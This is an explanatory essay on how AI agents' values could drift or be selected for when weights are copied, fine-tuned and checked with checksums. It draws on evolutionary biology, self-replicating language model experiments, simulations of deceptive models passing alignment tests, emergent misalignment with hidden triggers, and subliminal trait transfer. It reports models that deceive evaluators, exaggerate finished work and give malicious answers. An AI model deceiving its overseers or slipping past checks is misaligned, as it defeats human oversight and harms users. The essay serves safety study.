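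Nobody had tried to make these models less safe. The training rewarded success at the tasks and did nothing to maintain the earlier safety behaviour, so the models may have lost it much as a person loses a language they no longer speak. If so, they lost restraint rather than gained a new goal. The change is still lasting, and every exact copy of the updated weights would have it.

A checksum easily detects this kind of change, but it can't distinguish good updates from bad ones. The company's agents can't learn this way if it rejects every file that no longer matches the original. But if it accepts an updated file and records a new checksum, it also preserves whatever else the training changed.

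If each of the 1,000 agents trained on its own work, the company would soon have 1,000 different weights files and the variation the checksum was meant to prevent. Heylighen dismisses most fears about AI systems with goals of their own, but makes an exception for agents that can copy themselves with variation. The company's agents can't copy themselves, but the company would do it for them if it duplicated the self-trained agents that performed best.

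## Whether a system that can copy itself exactly goes on doing so

A company that copies its model weights exactly today may stop doing so within ten years. Heylighen's exception was for agents that copy themselves with variation, and selection could act on how accurately such agents copy as well as on how well they work. Evolution in software might stop if accurate copiers leave more descendants, but if inaccurate copiers leave more, competition will favor agents that don't use checksums to keep their copies exact.

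### Why selection lowers mutation rates

A mutation rate is a trait that offspring can inherit. Suppose an ordinary copier's errors ruin a share L of its offspring, while an exact copier ruins none. In each generation, the exact copiers then multiply faster than the others by a factor of

**1 / (1 − L)**

L is the fraction by which copying errors reduce a system's working descendants in each generation. It is nearly always positive, because there are more ways to damage a working system than to improve it. If L is 10%, the descendants of a single exact copier among 100 systems become the majority after 44 generations, even though they are no better at any task. Selection can therefore produce exact copying even in a program that has no goals, whereas an agent that reasoned as Omohundro describes would choose exact copying to protect its goal.

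Population geneticists call the general result the reduction principle. According to *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics*, the only mutation rate that no variant can beat in a large, randomly mating population in a constant environment is the lowest possible one, typically zero. *An Evolutionary Reduction Principle for Mutation Rates at Multiple Loci* (2009) traces the principle to models from the 1970s, which assumed that the population was already near equilibrium. In such a population, most of the available useful variants have already spread, so it has little to gain from further mutations.

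Selection can lower the mutation rate even when a population still has a lot to gain from mutations. In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) used Avida, a simulated world of small programs that copy themselves and run faster if they perform certain logic functions. They found that populations were fittest after about 15,000 generations when the mutation rate was about 4.6 changes per offspring, in programs of 100 instructions. They then made programs with that rate compete against otherwise identical programs with a rate of zero. The exact copiers drove the others extinct in all 50 runs, each time in fewer than 40 generations. The exact copiers could not improve, but they won before the other programs could produce an improvement large enough to survive.

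### Why organisms never reach zero

The geneticist Alfred Sturtevant asked in 1937 why selection had not reduced mutation rates to zero. He suspected that organisms might be unable to prevent every mutation. As *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* explains, part of the answer is that accuracy requires a cell to spend time and energy on proofreading and repair.

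Another reason is the drift barrier, which *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* credits to the biologist Michael Lynch. As the mutation rate falls, each further reduction helps less, until the benefit is so small that chance matters more than selection. As a rough rule, selection has little effect on advantages much smaller than one divided by the population size. Baehr and Call (2026) give both reasons in *Evolution of the highest fidelity DNA replication systems*. They put the human rate at about 100 new mutations per generation, and estimate it would be about 300 if human cells copied DNA only as accurately as the bacterium *E. coli*.

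Neither reason applies strongly to software. Checking a two-terabyte file takes very little computation compared with running the model. A program can also go from frequent errors to none in a single step, without a long series of ever smaller improvements. In a population of 1,000 agents, an exact copier that avoided a 10% loss of offspring would have an advantage a hundred times larger than the rough threshold below which chance outweighs selection.

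### Five ways for a language model to reproduce

Avida's programs are only distantly related to language models. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) tested what happens when a language model copies itself. The paper is a single-author preprint, and most of its models are tiny. Hintze distinguishes five modes of reproduction.

| Mode | What the offspring inherits | Source of changes | Result |
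|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights file | The exact weights | None | It replicates but cannot evolve |
| Rebuilding from a text | A text that includes a training program | Mistakes in writing out the text | Selection improves it, and unselected content drifts |
| Copying and mutating the weights | The altered weights | Random changes that the model's own program makes | It dies out, freezes or improves a little and stalls |
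| Teaching | A text and part of the parent's knowledge | Mistakes in writing out the text, and incomplete learning | The text survives almost exactly, the knowledge only in part |
| Copying, then fine-tuning | The weights and a collection of training texts | Changes to the training texts | Not tested |

Hintze did not test the first mode either, because other researchers had already shown that AI agents can copy their own weights files. Such copying is replication without evolution, since exact copies leave both terms of the Price equation at zero.

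Most of the other modes need a program that builds or copies a model. Hintze gave nine leading models a description of what the program had to do, and five wrote a working program whose offspring could also reproduce. Two of seven mid-sized open-weight models also succeeded, but none of eighteen models he ran locally did.

### Models rebuilt from an inherited text

In the second mode, a network responds to the prompt "Let there be life!" by writing out a program of a few thousand characters. Hintze's sandbox runs the program, which builds a new network and trains it to write out the same text. The sandbox then prompts the new network, and the cycle repeats. The sandbox picks each character at random according to the network's probabilities, so a network that has memorised the text badly makes more mistakes, which its offspring inherit.

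The first version made exact copies in 43 of 60 attempts. All the other copies had fatal errors, because almost any change breaks a computer program. Hintze then added comments, which the computer ignores when it runs the program. In one copy, the word "ever" in a comment became "evs.", and all 20 of that copy's offspring had the same mistake.

He built a deliberately poor copier to see whether selection would improve copying. Only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. The program read its training settings from 48 lines of simple arithmetic, which could change without breaking it. A hundred of these models competed for 16 generations. Each had the same computing budget and used whatever remained after its own training to produce offspring.

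The rate of exact copying rose from 5.5% to 92%. If errors were independent, the error rate fell from about one character in 950 to one in 33,000. Two mutations caused this, one that made the network slightly wider and one that made it learn faster. All 88 working models in the last generation had both. The mutations spread because accurate copiers had more working offspring, although nobody rewarded accuracy directly.

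This was only one population, and an earlier run shows how much the result depends on the rule for choosing parents. In that run, Hintze favoured models that took few resources to train. A mutant that hardly trained filled 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation. If the company duplicated whichever agents cost least to produce, it too could select for careless copying, unless it also checked that the copies worked.

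Accurate copying protects the whole text, including parts that don't affect reproduction, but those parts can change while copying is still imperfect. Hintze followed one lineage whose text included 100 facts written as questions and answers. At each step he replaced the parent with the better of two offspring, selecting for accurate and efficient reproduction, not for knowledge of the facts. After 300 steps, 26 of the fact lines had changed. A question about which sport people play at Wimbledon now began "Sporo played". The model answered all 100 questions at the start and 84 at the end. If the rate was steady, each line had about a 0.1% chance of changing per step, so half of them would have changed after roughly 700 steps.

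A second lineage carried a short story in its comments. Two deletions removed 40% of the story and reduced the resources needed for every later copy. A third lineage carried a table of instructions for a simple game in which the player catches small blocks and avoids large ones, and it was selected only on its score. Its training program deliberately varied the table but not the rest of the text, and the lineage reached a perfect score in 107 steps. Parts of its copying code deteriorated during that time. One mutation doubled the resources needed for most copies, and another left the program unable to write three of the twelve letters used in the table.

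Hintze did not measure values, and networks this small (about 10,000 to 1.2 million weights) have nothing resembling them. Still, the two kinds of content suggest two ways an agent's values could change if its copying were imperfect. Selection would act on a value that affected how often the agent reproduced, as with the game table. If a value had no effect on reproduction, only accurate copying would preserve it, as with the facts. A concern for strangers who never become customers might be of this second kind.

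### Populations that switched off their own mutations

In the third mode, the offspring inherits the weights directly. The parent writes a program that loads the parent's weights, changes a few at random and saves the result as the offspring. A mistake in writing this program can affect the offspring, but only the changed weights pass to later generations. Each program also contains a table for the block-catching game, and models with better scores have more offspring.

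Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 models at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. The starting model handled half of the falling blocks correctly. At every rate, the working models improved to only 57 to 60% on average, and no population came close to a perfect score. Random changes to the weights affected both the copying program and the game table. The copying program took up most of the text, so most changes that had any effect broke it. At the highest rate, most populations died out because damage accumulated faster than selection removed it.

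Twelve populations at that rate survived because their models stopped mutating. In each population, every offspring had exactly the same weights as its parent for 20 generations in a row. Nearly all the working models had acquired the same error, a "#" sign in the line that was supposed to mutate the weights. The sign makes the computer ignore the rest of the line, so the program still copied the weights but no longer changed them. Such a model takes over because none of its offspring are fatally damaged. The same error arose independently in all 12 populations, which is better evidence than the single population of the earlier experiment.

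Hintze then tried to prevent freezing by giving every exact copy a fitness of zero. He ran 80 more populations, 20 at each mutation rate, and all of them died out. Some accumulated too much damage, and others produced too few altered offspring to continue. Both were hard to avoid at his settings. The model had 10,761 weights, and the highest rate gave each a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing, so about a third of the offspring would be exact copies. At the lowest rate, about 97% would be exact copies, and a generation of 100 would have about a 4% chance of containing no altered copy, which would end the population immediately.

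These populations could freeze because the models themselves wrote the program that contained the mutating step. But the company's engineers fine-tune its agents from outside, so a change in an agent's files can't stop the fine-tuning. Freezing, if it happens late, could also preserve drifted values as firmly as it would have preserved the original ones. The 12 populations stopped changing only after earlier mutations had altered their weights.

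### Teaching a larger model

Hintze's fourth mode used Qwen3-0.6B, a real pretrained model with 0.6 billion weights. The model was too small to devise a replication program itself, so he first trained it to write one out. The program had the parent generate a large amount of text and trained a child network, starting from random weights, to match the parent's probabilities for each next token. It also trained the child on the program itself.

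The child learned to copy the program while it still lacked most of its parent's capabilities. After about a billion tokens, most of the programs it wrote out worked and many were exact copies. After two billion, it had recovered only about a third of its parent's margin over chance, averaged across seven benchmarks. For example, if the parent scores 61% on a multiple-choice test where guessing scores 25%, a child that recovered a third of the margin would score 37%. Hintze's best-fitting curve levels off at about 41% of the margin, but a straight line fits the data as well, so the experiment can't show where the improvement would stop.

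The child matched its parent best on text like the parent's own unprompted writing, and it kept more of the facts the parent was most confident about. A value that an agent expresses only in rare situations might therefore be among the first to disappear when one model is trained to imitate another, although nobody has tested this here. Copying a model this way is also expensive and loses much of its ability. Training the child on two billion tokens took about two days on a rented data-centre chip, whereas copying the file takes a few moments.

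The untested fifth mode avoids these problems and is the closest to what companies do. A model could copy its weights exactly, keeping all its ability, and then fine-tune the copy on a collection of texts, which it would also pass on in altered form. Hintze calls this "Lamarckian self-modification", after the idea that parents pass on what they acquire during their lives. His results give little reason to expect such a lineage to freeze. Fine-tuning usually leaves a working model, so L would be much smaller than for a program that one wrong character can break. Some of the changes would also be deliberate improvements.

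### When a frozen lineage loses

Exact copying wins when no useful improvement is left to find, or when finding one takes too long. But a lineage that never changes can lose to a rival that has found something better. In Hintze's weight-copying experiment, each extra block that a model handled correctly multiplied its fitness by 1.2. A rival that handled all 80 blocks would leave about 340 times as many offspring as an unchanging model that handled 48. No such rival appeared in any of his populations, but outsiders could not enter those populations as they can enter a market.

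Exact copiers usually lost in one Avida experiment, where Clune and colleagues built a much simpler world with a large improvement only a few mutations away. Over 300 generations, exact copiers took over in only 2 of 250 contests, while programs with the best long-term mutation rate took over in 238. But when the researchers let the mutation rate evolve in this world through many changes of environment, it fell far below the best long-term rate. After each change, more accurate copiers could gain ground until a useful mutation appeared, and because they lowered the mutation rate, the next useful mutation took longer to appear.

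How often conditions change therefore matters. In a mathematical model by Palmer and Feldman (2012), in *Survivability Is More Fundamental Than Evolvability*, each organism has one of two versions of a gene, and each version suits one of two environments. If the environment never changes and the population is very large, lineages with lower and lower mutation rates take over in turn. If it switches every T generations on average, the eventual winner is the lineage with a mutation rate of about

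**1 / T**

That lineage changes often enough to adapt soon after a switch, but not so often that it keeps losing the right version. A lineage that copies too accurately can die out early. In a population of 10,000 where every member began with the wrong version, the most accurate lineages usually died out within a few hundred generations, before their accuracy could help them.

*Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* (Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar effect in Avida's more complex world. The programs started with a mutation rate of 0.001 per instruction. In constant conditions, the rate fell to about 0.000007, or one change in every 1,400 offspring. When the rewarded tasks switched about every 30 generations, it stayed near 0.0009, or one change in every 11 offspring. The rate also fell when the tasks switched every three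 generations, which was too fast for the programs to keep up. In an entirely new world, programs from the 30-generation regime evolved the ability to perform a median of 42 out of 127 tasks, compared with 30 for the original program.

Suppose the company replaces its agents every month and the market changes every two years. T is then 24, and the formula would favour a lineage in which about 4% of copies changed each month. But the formula assumes that changes are random and that the right one is always a single step away. The company can instead adapt to a new market deliberately, without changing the file it copies, by giving the same weights new instructions or letting the agents take notes.

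A frozen lineage can lose to competitors without any drift in its own values. If customers moved from the company's agents to a rival's, the company's remaining agents could all still be exact copies of the original, but the values across all agents in use would change through selection alone. The company would then have a strong reason to replace its master file with a more competitive one.

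## What human modification adds

A company can replace its master file without getting around its own checksums. Its engineers fine-tune the old weights, test the result, compute a checksum of the new file and send both to the machines that run the agents. From then on, the machines accept only the new version, just as they would if an attacker had replaced the reference value. When the company makes the change, though, the check is working properly, because it confirms that a machine is running the file the company approved.

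An update can change a population much faster than selection can. If the fine-tuning gives the new version an unintended goal and the company updates all 1,000 agents in the same month, the share of agents with that goal goes from 0% to 100% in one round. The lone variant in the earlier example, with its 10% advantage, needed 73 rounds to become the majority. In the Price equation for the update, the copying term is +1, and the selection term is zero because every agent has exactly one successor.

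### Who makes the variants and who chooses among them

Selection acts when several versions of an agent run at the same time, as they do across a market and often within one company. Each usual way of changing an agent produces a variant that passes at least one integrity check.

| Change | What a checksum on the weights shows | What decides how many copies run |
|---|---|---|
| The developer fine-tunes a model or trains a new version | A match, once the developer issues a new reference checksum | Whether the developer releases it and customers buy it |
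| An outsider alters a model whose weights anyone can download | A match with the outsider's checksum, but not with the original developer's | How many people download it and how much hardware they give it |
| A customer rewrites an agent's instructions | A match with the original, because the weights are the same | How many agents the customer runs with those instructions |

A version can also gain copies without being sold, as when a manager moves hardware from slow agents to fast ones. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, describes the wider industry in the same terms. Developers pass traits on when they fine-tune an earlier model or reuse its data or architecture, and they add variation when they change the data or the training objective. Benchmark scores influence which models get funding and users, and so which ones developers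 build on next.

### Why exact copying makes selection more reliable

Once several versions are in use, Fisher's theorem applies, and the fittest version takes over if copying is exact. A checksum helps make copying exact by keeping accidental changes out of every version, including versions that people introduced.

Suppose version B makes up 10% of the agents, and each B agent leaves 1.1 copies a month for every one that each A agent leaves. If all copies are exact, B is the majority after 24 months. If a tenth of B's copies come out as A instead, each B agent leaves only 0.99 new Bs, and B slowly disappears, so the copying errors protect version A.

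Biologists have a name for a related effect, the "survival of the flattest". Picture fitness as the height of a landscape in which nearby points are similar designs. Inexact copying scatters offspring around their parent, so a population on a tall, narrow peak keeps losing offspring down the sides. For a smooth, bell-shaped peak and random copying errors, Harris calculates the population's long-run growth per generation as

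**λ = f × [ 2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)) ]^(d/2)**

where f is the height of the peak, d is the number of traits that vary, and ν is the variance of the copying errors divided by the square of the peak's width. Take two traits. A peak of height 2 with ν = 1 gives a growth rate of 0.76, while a peak of height 1 that is ten times as wide (ν = 0.01) gives 0.90. The lower peak wins. With exact copying ν is zero, so each population grows at the full height of its peak and the taller one wins easily. A version that engineers have tuned very closely to what buyers reward resembles the narrow peak, and checksums allow it to keep its whole advantage.

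### Harris's tree of programs

Engineers rarely change a model by small random errors, and Harris expects AI systems that design their own successors to change even more abruptly. He therefore replaces the landscape with an endless tree in which each program designs the next ones and no branch returns to an earlier program. About 7 × 10^2408239965311 different programs could fit in one terabyte of memory, and nearly all of them would crash or do nothing useful.

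People control fitness in this model, because they decide how much computing power each program's descendants get. They don't control which successors a program proposes. If y(t) lists how much of each program there is in generation t, then

**y(t + 1) = Q F y(t)**

F multiplies each program by its fitness, and Q divides the result among its possible successors according to how likely the program is to design each one. People still do much of the designing at the company, so Q would have to describe the engineers and their tools together.

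Average fitness does not have to rise here. If every program has only one possible successor and each is worse than the last, average fitness can fall towards zero even though people reward quality, because they never get a better program to choose. A program's long-term success depends on its whole line of descent, which Harris measures with a lineage exponent:

**g = the limit of Z(s)^(1/s) as s grows**

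Z(s) is the total quantity of descendants after s generations, starting from one unit of the program. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. For A, Z(s) rises to 3 and stays there, while for B it reaches 4 by the third generation and 512 by the tenth. The lineage exponent is 1 for A and 2 for B, so B's descendants take over, although anyone comparing the two original programs would have picked A. The company can measure this quarter's sales but cannot measure a lineage exponent in advance.

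Exact copying changes the result. Harris assumes that every program has at least a fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only locked copies. Suppose the first program has a fitness of 2, a tenth of its offspring are locked copies, and the rest are redesigned programs whose fitness is 1 and never improves. Without the locked copies, average fitness would stay at 1. With them, locked copies make up 64% of the population after five generations and 98% after ten.

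Harris proves that this happens in general if fitness has an upper limit. Average fitness then converges to the highest value that any line of descent can reach or approach, and locked copies take over the population. If each program has only a chance η of producing something at least as fit as itself, long-run growth has a lower bound, but average fitness may rise and fall forever. A file that the company archives with a checksum and keeps in use is close to being a locked copy. Such files make it more likely that the best-selling version so far will survive every later design mistake, whatever its values.

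Whether this is good for people depends on how well fitness matches what they want. If the expected benefit from a program changes smoothly with its fitness and stays within fixed limits, the population's expected benefit converges to its value at maximum fitness, which could still be low. If one bad program can cause a catastrophe, convergence gives little protection, because a share that shrinks towards zero may still include that program. And if fitness has no upper limit, programs with a fitness of zero can remain a large part of the population, even with locking.

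Harris calls the model extremely simplified. The AI systems don't communicate, form coalitions or react to what people do, and they can't change how they design successors in response to the rest of the population. The tree also rules out merging two programs or reusing part of an old one, both of which real developers do routinely.

### What happens when evaluators can be fooled

Harris uses the model to examine deception. He splits fitness into a part that comes from real capability and a part that comes from misleading the people who judge the programs:

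**fitness = f(capability) + f(deception)**

He assumes that the two parts vary and are inherited independently. With locked copies and limited fitness, selection then drives both to their maximum. If capability can contribute up to 10 and deception up to 3, the population's fitness approaches 13, and it outcompetes a fully capable but honest program with a fitness of 10. The result holds only if deception raises fitness overall. If evaluators caught deceivers often enough to reverse that, the same mathematics would favour honesty.

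Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective results, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgement. Programs might still exploit flaws in the task, but selection would no longer specifically favour programs that mislead people. The company could do this for payroll calculations, where it can check the answer, but less easily for a letter that has to satisfy an angry customer.

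Eicher's simulation looks at imperfect tests in more detail. Each simulated model is a set of "beliefs", and each belief has two numbers, one for its true value to the world and one for how good it looks on an alignment test. A deceptive belief looks good but does harm. Models with higher test scores are more likely to be parents of the next generation. Eicher ran each setting 50 times and varied both the strength of selection and the correlation ρ between appearance and true value. When both numbers follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

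**1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π**

This gives 25% when the test is uninformative (ρ = 0), about 10% when ρ is 0.8 and zero when the test is perfect.

In the simplest version, offspring were exact copies of their parents. With an uninformative test, the share of deceptive beliefs ended at 34.7% on average, because selection favored beliefs that looked good, whether or not they were harmful. With a perfect test, the share ended at zero. Stronger selection made the population settle sooner but hardly changed where it settled, as one would expect from Fisher's theorem when the only variants are those present at the start.

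Another version drew beliefs from beneficial, neutral and deceptive clusters. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the beliefs, deceptive beliefs made up 31.8% of the final population. The rise is probably smaller than it looks, because the neutral cluster also contains some beliefs that look good but do harm.

Eicher let offspring replace some of their beliefs with new ones, to represent fine-tuning and changes in training data. This gave selection much more variation to act on. Under the strongest selection, the average test score was 0.962 with these changes and 0.698 without them. But true value fell slightly as selection became stronger, from −0.058 to −0.083.

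Eicher also tried to improve the testing. Adding questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs did not help on its own, and true value fell by 0.060. Using an evaluator that gradually got better at telling appearance from value reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but test scores also fell. Combining both measures with new variation worked best, cutting the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raising true value by 0.122. Eicher concludes that test scores improved as well, but the reported difference is −0.006, which is indistinguishable from zero.

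The simulation includes no language models. Its beliefs act independently, most keep a fixed value, and all evaluators apply the same standard. It therefore supports the claim that the mechanism is coherent more strongly than the claim that real developers are selecting for deceptive models.

### The case that bred systems need not become selfish

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's minimal conditions for natural selection, but deny that much follows from this. They use Godfrey-Smith's later framework, in which a process can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions, such as how accurately individuals copy and whether success depends on their own features. In the most Darwinian processes, evolution is blind, and small random changes accumulate down separate family trees. AI development differs because developers borrow ideas from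 rivals' models as well as from their own earlier ones, so the family trees are not separate. Developers also make large changes at once. Above all, they have some idea of what a change will do and choose which results to keep. The more a process is directed in this way by intelligent agents, the less Darwinian it is.

Boudry and Friederich consider deliberate selection the most important of these differences. Lewontin's conditions hold for both wolves in a forest and dogs in a kennel, but breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive animals or preventing them from breeding. They accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. He uses the broad meaning, which includes breeding, to show that AI systems are subject to natural selection, but his conclusion about selfishness holds only for blind selection.

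They consider an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard AI systems are domesticated, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild. Domesticated animals and AI systems can still be dangerous, because the traits they are bred for depend on what the breeders want. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could develop lethal AI systems while fully controlling which ones it copied.

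They don't think competition between breeders has to change this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety and an airline that neglects it may not survive. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, despite early predictions that competition would erode its standards. In his shorter essay, also titled *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry extends the argument to rival states, because even governments that want AI weapons want them to obey orders.

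Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI differs from aircraft and reactors in two ways. AI has so many uses that regulators can't list every way it might fail, and engineers understand its inner workings poorly. They reply that breeders worked for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. Some of the breeders' experiments went wrong, as when new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous, but the breeders were still choosing the traits they wanted.

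They also consider an AI system that realises how people are selecting it and hides its selfishness to pass. They answer that such a system would already have to be somewhat selfish, so selection can't be what made it selfish. For the process to count as Darwinian, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without the designers ever noticing and selecting against it. They have seen no convincing reason to expect that. They leave open that AI deception might cause a catastrophe in some other way.

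### Breeders who compete or judge by appearances

The comparison with dogs works best when one breeder controls the whole population and can see the trait that matters. A breeder who destroys a vicious dog loses only that dog, but a company that withdraws its best-selling agent for cutting corners may also lose customers to a rival that keeps selling a similar one. The rival may do this just to win the customers, even if it has no wish for an agent that cuts corners.

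Aviation avoided this problem partly because crashes are public and ruin the airline responsible. Boudry and Friederich say the lesson depends on strict regulation, liability laws and consumers who value safety. An insurer's agent that approves claims quickly by skipping fraud checks may look excellent for a year, and honest policyholders will pay for most of the fraud through higher premiums. Because the insurer doesn't see the harm at once or bear all of it, competition gives the agent's seller little reason to fix the fault.

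Breeders can also select for the wrong trait without knowing it. Boudry and Friederich quote a sentence from Darwin that limits their argument: "Man can act only on external and visible characters". One of 20 candidates for the company's next release might exaggerate how much work it has finished, like the agents with misleading notes described earlier. Choosing at random would give that candidate only a 5% chance, but if the company chose by customer ratings, it might well select that candidate and then make 1,000 perfect copies of it.

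Boudry and Friederich may still be right that competition between sellers won't produce an agent that wants to survive or dominate. But the company wanted its agents to keep the same values for ten years, and an agent that has become dishonest has not kept them. Their point about circularity is also weaker against this kind of change, because selection can only spread a trait that some variant already has, while fine-tuning can introduce a new one by accident.

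### Changes that nobody meant to make

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, it praised Nazi ideology, said that AI should enslave humans, and suggested that a user who was tired of her husband could hire a hitman. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for the more capable GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

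The same insecure code did not produce a similar effect when the user in the training examples explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model responds to the intent that the examples imply. Someone who secretly gives a user insecure code is malicious, and a model that learns to write like that person may learn the malice as well as the coding.

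An ordinary acceptance test could miss the change. The researchers also trained models that were misaligned only when a request contained a particular trigger, such as a certain word. A company that never used that trigger in testing would see nothing wrong, approve the file and issue its checksum. Stopping the training early is not a simple remedy. In experiments on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a difference in misalignment between models trained on secure and insecure code appeared after about 40 steps. The model had already begun to learn the coding task by then, and its coding kept changing afterwards.

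Anyone can do the same to a model with downloadable weights. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. The researchers then tried to repair the model by adjusting its internal activity towards honesty as it ran. This raised its score on an honesty test from 46.2% to as much as 79.4%, so a company that measured only honesty would have thought it better than the original model, which scored 56.3%. But the repaired model still gave misaligned answers at least 20.8% of the time.

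The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the rate for the original insecure-code model was 20% on the eight selected questions but only 6% on a set of 48 fixed in advance. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the training data. They also found that most of the apparent quick recovery that earlier work had attributed to a little further training disappeared once they controlled for answer length.

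*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight open-weight models fine-tuned on thirteen datasets and measures eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. Two models with the same overall rate of misaligned answers can be misaligned in entirely different ways. If the company had set a 1% limit on that rate, two successive versions could both pass while behaving badly in different situations.

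The tendency may already be in the original weights. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a pattern of internal activity that existed in the model before fine-tuning and that four unrelated kinds of harmful training data all draw on. Suppressing the pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised them to as much as 45.4%. If that is right, a checksum on the original file also preserves the harmful pattern, and a narrow update can activate it.

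### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A careful reader could have found the flaws in the training data for the insecure-code experiments. Betley and colleagues made the problem harder to see by fine-tuning GPT-4o on lists of numbers from a model they had told to be evil, leaving that instruction out of the data. The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers, mostly when the questions had the same format as the training examples. But the data still contained clues, since the lists often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911.

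Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) found in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* that a trait can pass between models even when the data show no sign of it. A "teacher" model with some trait, such as a preference for owls, generates sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers acquires the trait. In one test, students named owls as their favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with about 12% without this training (Particle.news, *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*). Misalignment passed on in the same way. Students of a misaligned teacher produced harmful answers even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with negative associations, according to Nature Asia, the journal's regional news site.

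The effect seems to depend on a common origin. Cloud, Le and colleagues state in *Subliminal Learning*, an earlier account of the work, that it occurs only when teacher and student share the same base model. The published version may soften this claim a little, since a summary on the DAIR.AI Academy website, also called *Subliminal Learning*, mentions new experiments in which traits passed between networks with different starting weights. These experiments used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and not language.

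Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. The effect has been most reliable in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily test that explanation on those models. Nature Asia adds that the traits in the main study were simple, such as favourite animals and trees. Nobody has yet shown that a complicated set of values passes between models in this way.

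The company would still have reason to be careful about training its next version on its agents' old work. Suppose fine-tuning on bad examples has made a few agents misaligned, and the engineers collect 100,000 of their payroll calculations, check that every sum is right and use them as training data. The new version could still pick up the misalignment. Researchers have found this effect most often when both models start from the same base model, as they do here. A rival that trained a different base model on the same calculations would run less risk.

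## How much checking holds selection back

The company can't prevent every unwanted change in its agents, but it may only need to stop the changed agents from spreading. A variant spreads only if it gains copies faster than the company's checks remove them, so the smaller its advantage, the less thorough the checks need to be. The numbers in the first two parts below are made up for illustration.

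### The break-even point

Let a variant multiply 1 + s times as fast as the original, so that s = 0.03 is a 3% advantage. In each generation, checks remove a share r of the variants. The ratio of variants to originals then changes each generation by a factor of

**(1 + s) × (1 − r)**

The variant declines if this factor is below 1, which means that

**r > s / (1 + s)**

With one generation a month, the results for three advantages are:

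| Advantage (s) | Share of variants the checks must remove each month | Months from 1 in 1,000 to half, with no checks | The same, if checks remove 5% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 2.9% | 234 | The variant declines |
| 0.10 | 9.1% | 73 | 157 |
| 1 | 50% | 10 | 11 |

Even without checks, a variant with a 3% advantage would take almost 20 years to become the majority, which is longer than the company's ten years. A variant that multiplies twice as fast as the original would take ten months, and a weak check would delay it by only one month. When the advantage is between these two, a check that is too weak to stop the variant can still delay its majority beyond the ten years. For example, removing 5% of the variant's copies each month doesn't stop a variant with a 10% advantage, but it would then take about thirteen years to become the majority instead of six.

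The less often the company checks, the larger the share of variants each check must remove. If it makes new copies every month but checks only once a year, a 10% advantage compounds to a factor of 3.14 between checks. Each check must then remove 68% of the variants, compared with 9% for monthly checks.

New variants may also keep appearing. Let each copy of an original have a probability m of changing after the check, so that the change escapes until the following month. If variants make up a share x of the agents, their share next month is about (1 + s)(1 − r)x + m. It stops moving at

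**x = m / [ 1 − (1 + s)(1 − r) ]**

With m = 0.0001, s = 0.03 and r = 0.10, the share of variants settles near 0.14%, or between one and two of the 1,000 agents. If r is 3%, just above the threshold, the formula gives 11%, but the population would take centuries to reach that share and would have only about 1.1% variants after ten years. A perfect check would reduce the share to m, 0.01%, but no lower, because changes that arise after one check last until the next.

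All this assumes that the advantage stays constant, that the population is large enough for chance effects to average out, and that checks never remove an original by mistake. Chance mostly helps the company, because most variants die out while they are rare. The most important assumption is that a check has the same probability r of catching any variant, however many checks it has already passed.

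### Variants that the checks never find

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 agents are variants with a 10% advantage. For 90 of them, the monthly check has a 50% chance of catching each one, but it always misses the other 10. On average it removes 45% of the variants in the first month, about five times the threshold. The variants' share falls from 10% to about 2% in six months. By then most of the remaining variants are the kind the check misses, so the variants' share starts to rise, and they become the majority after four years.

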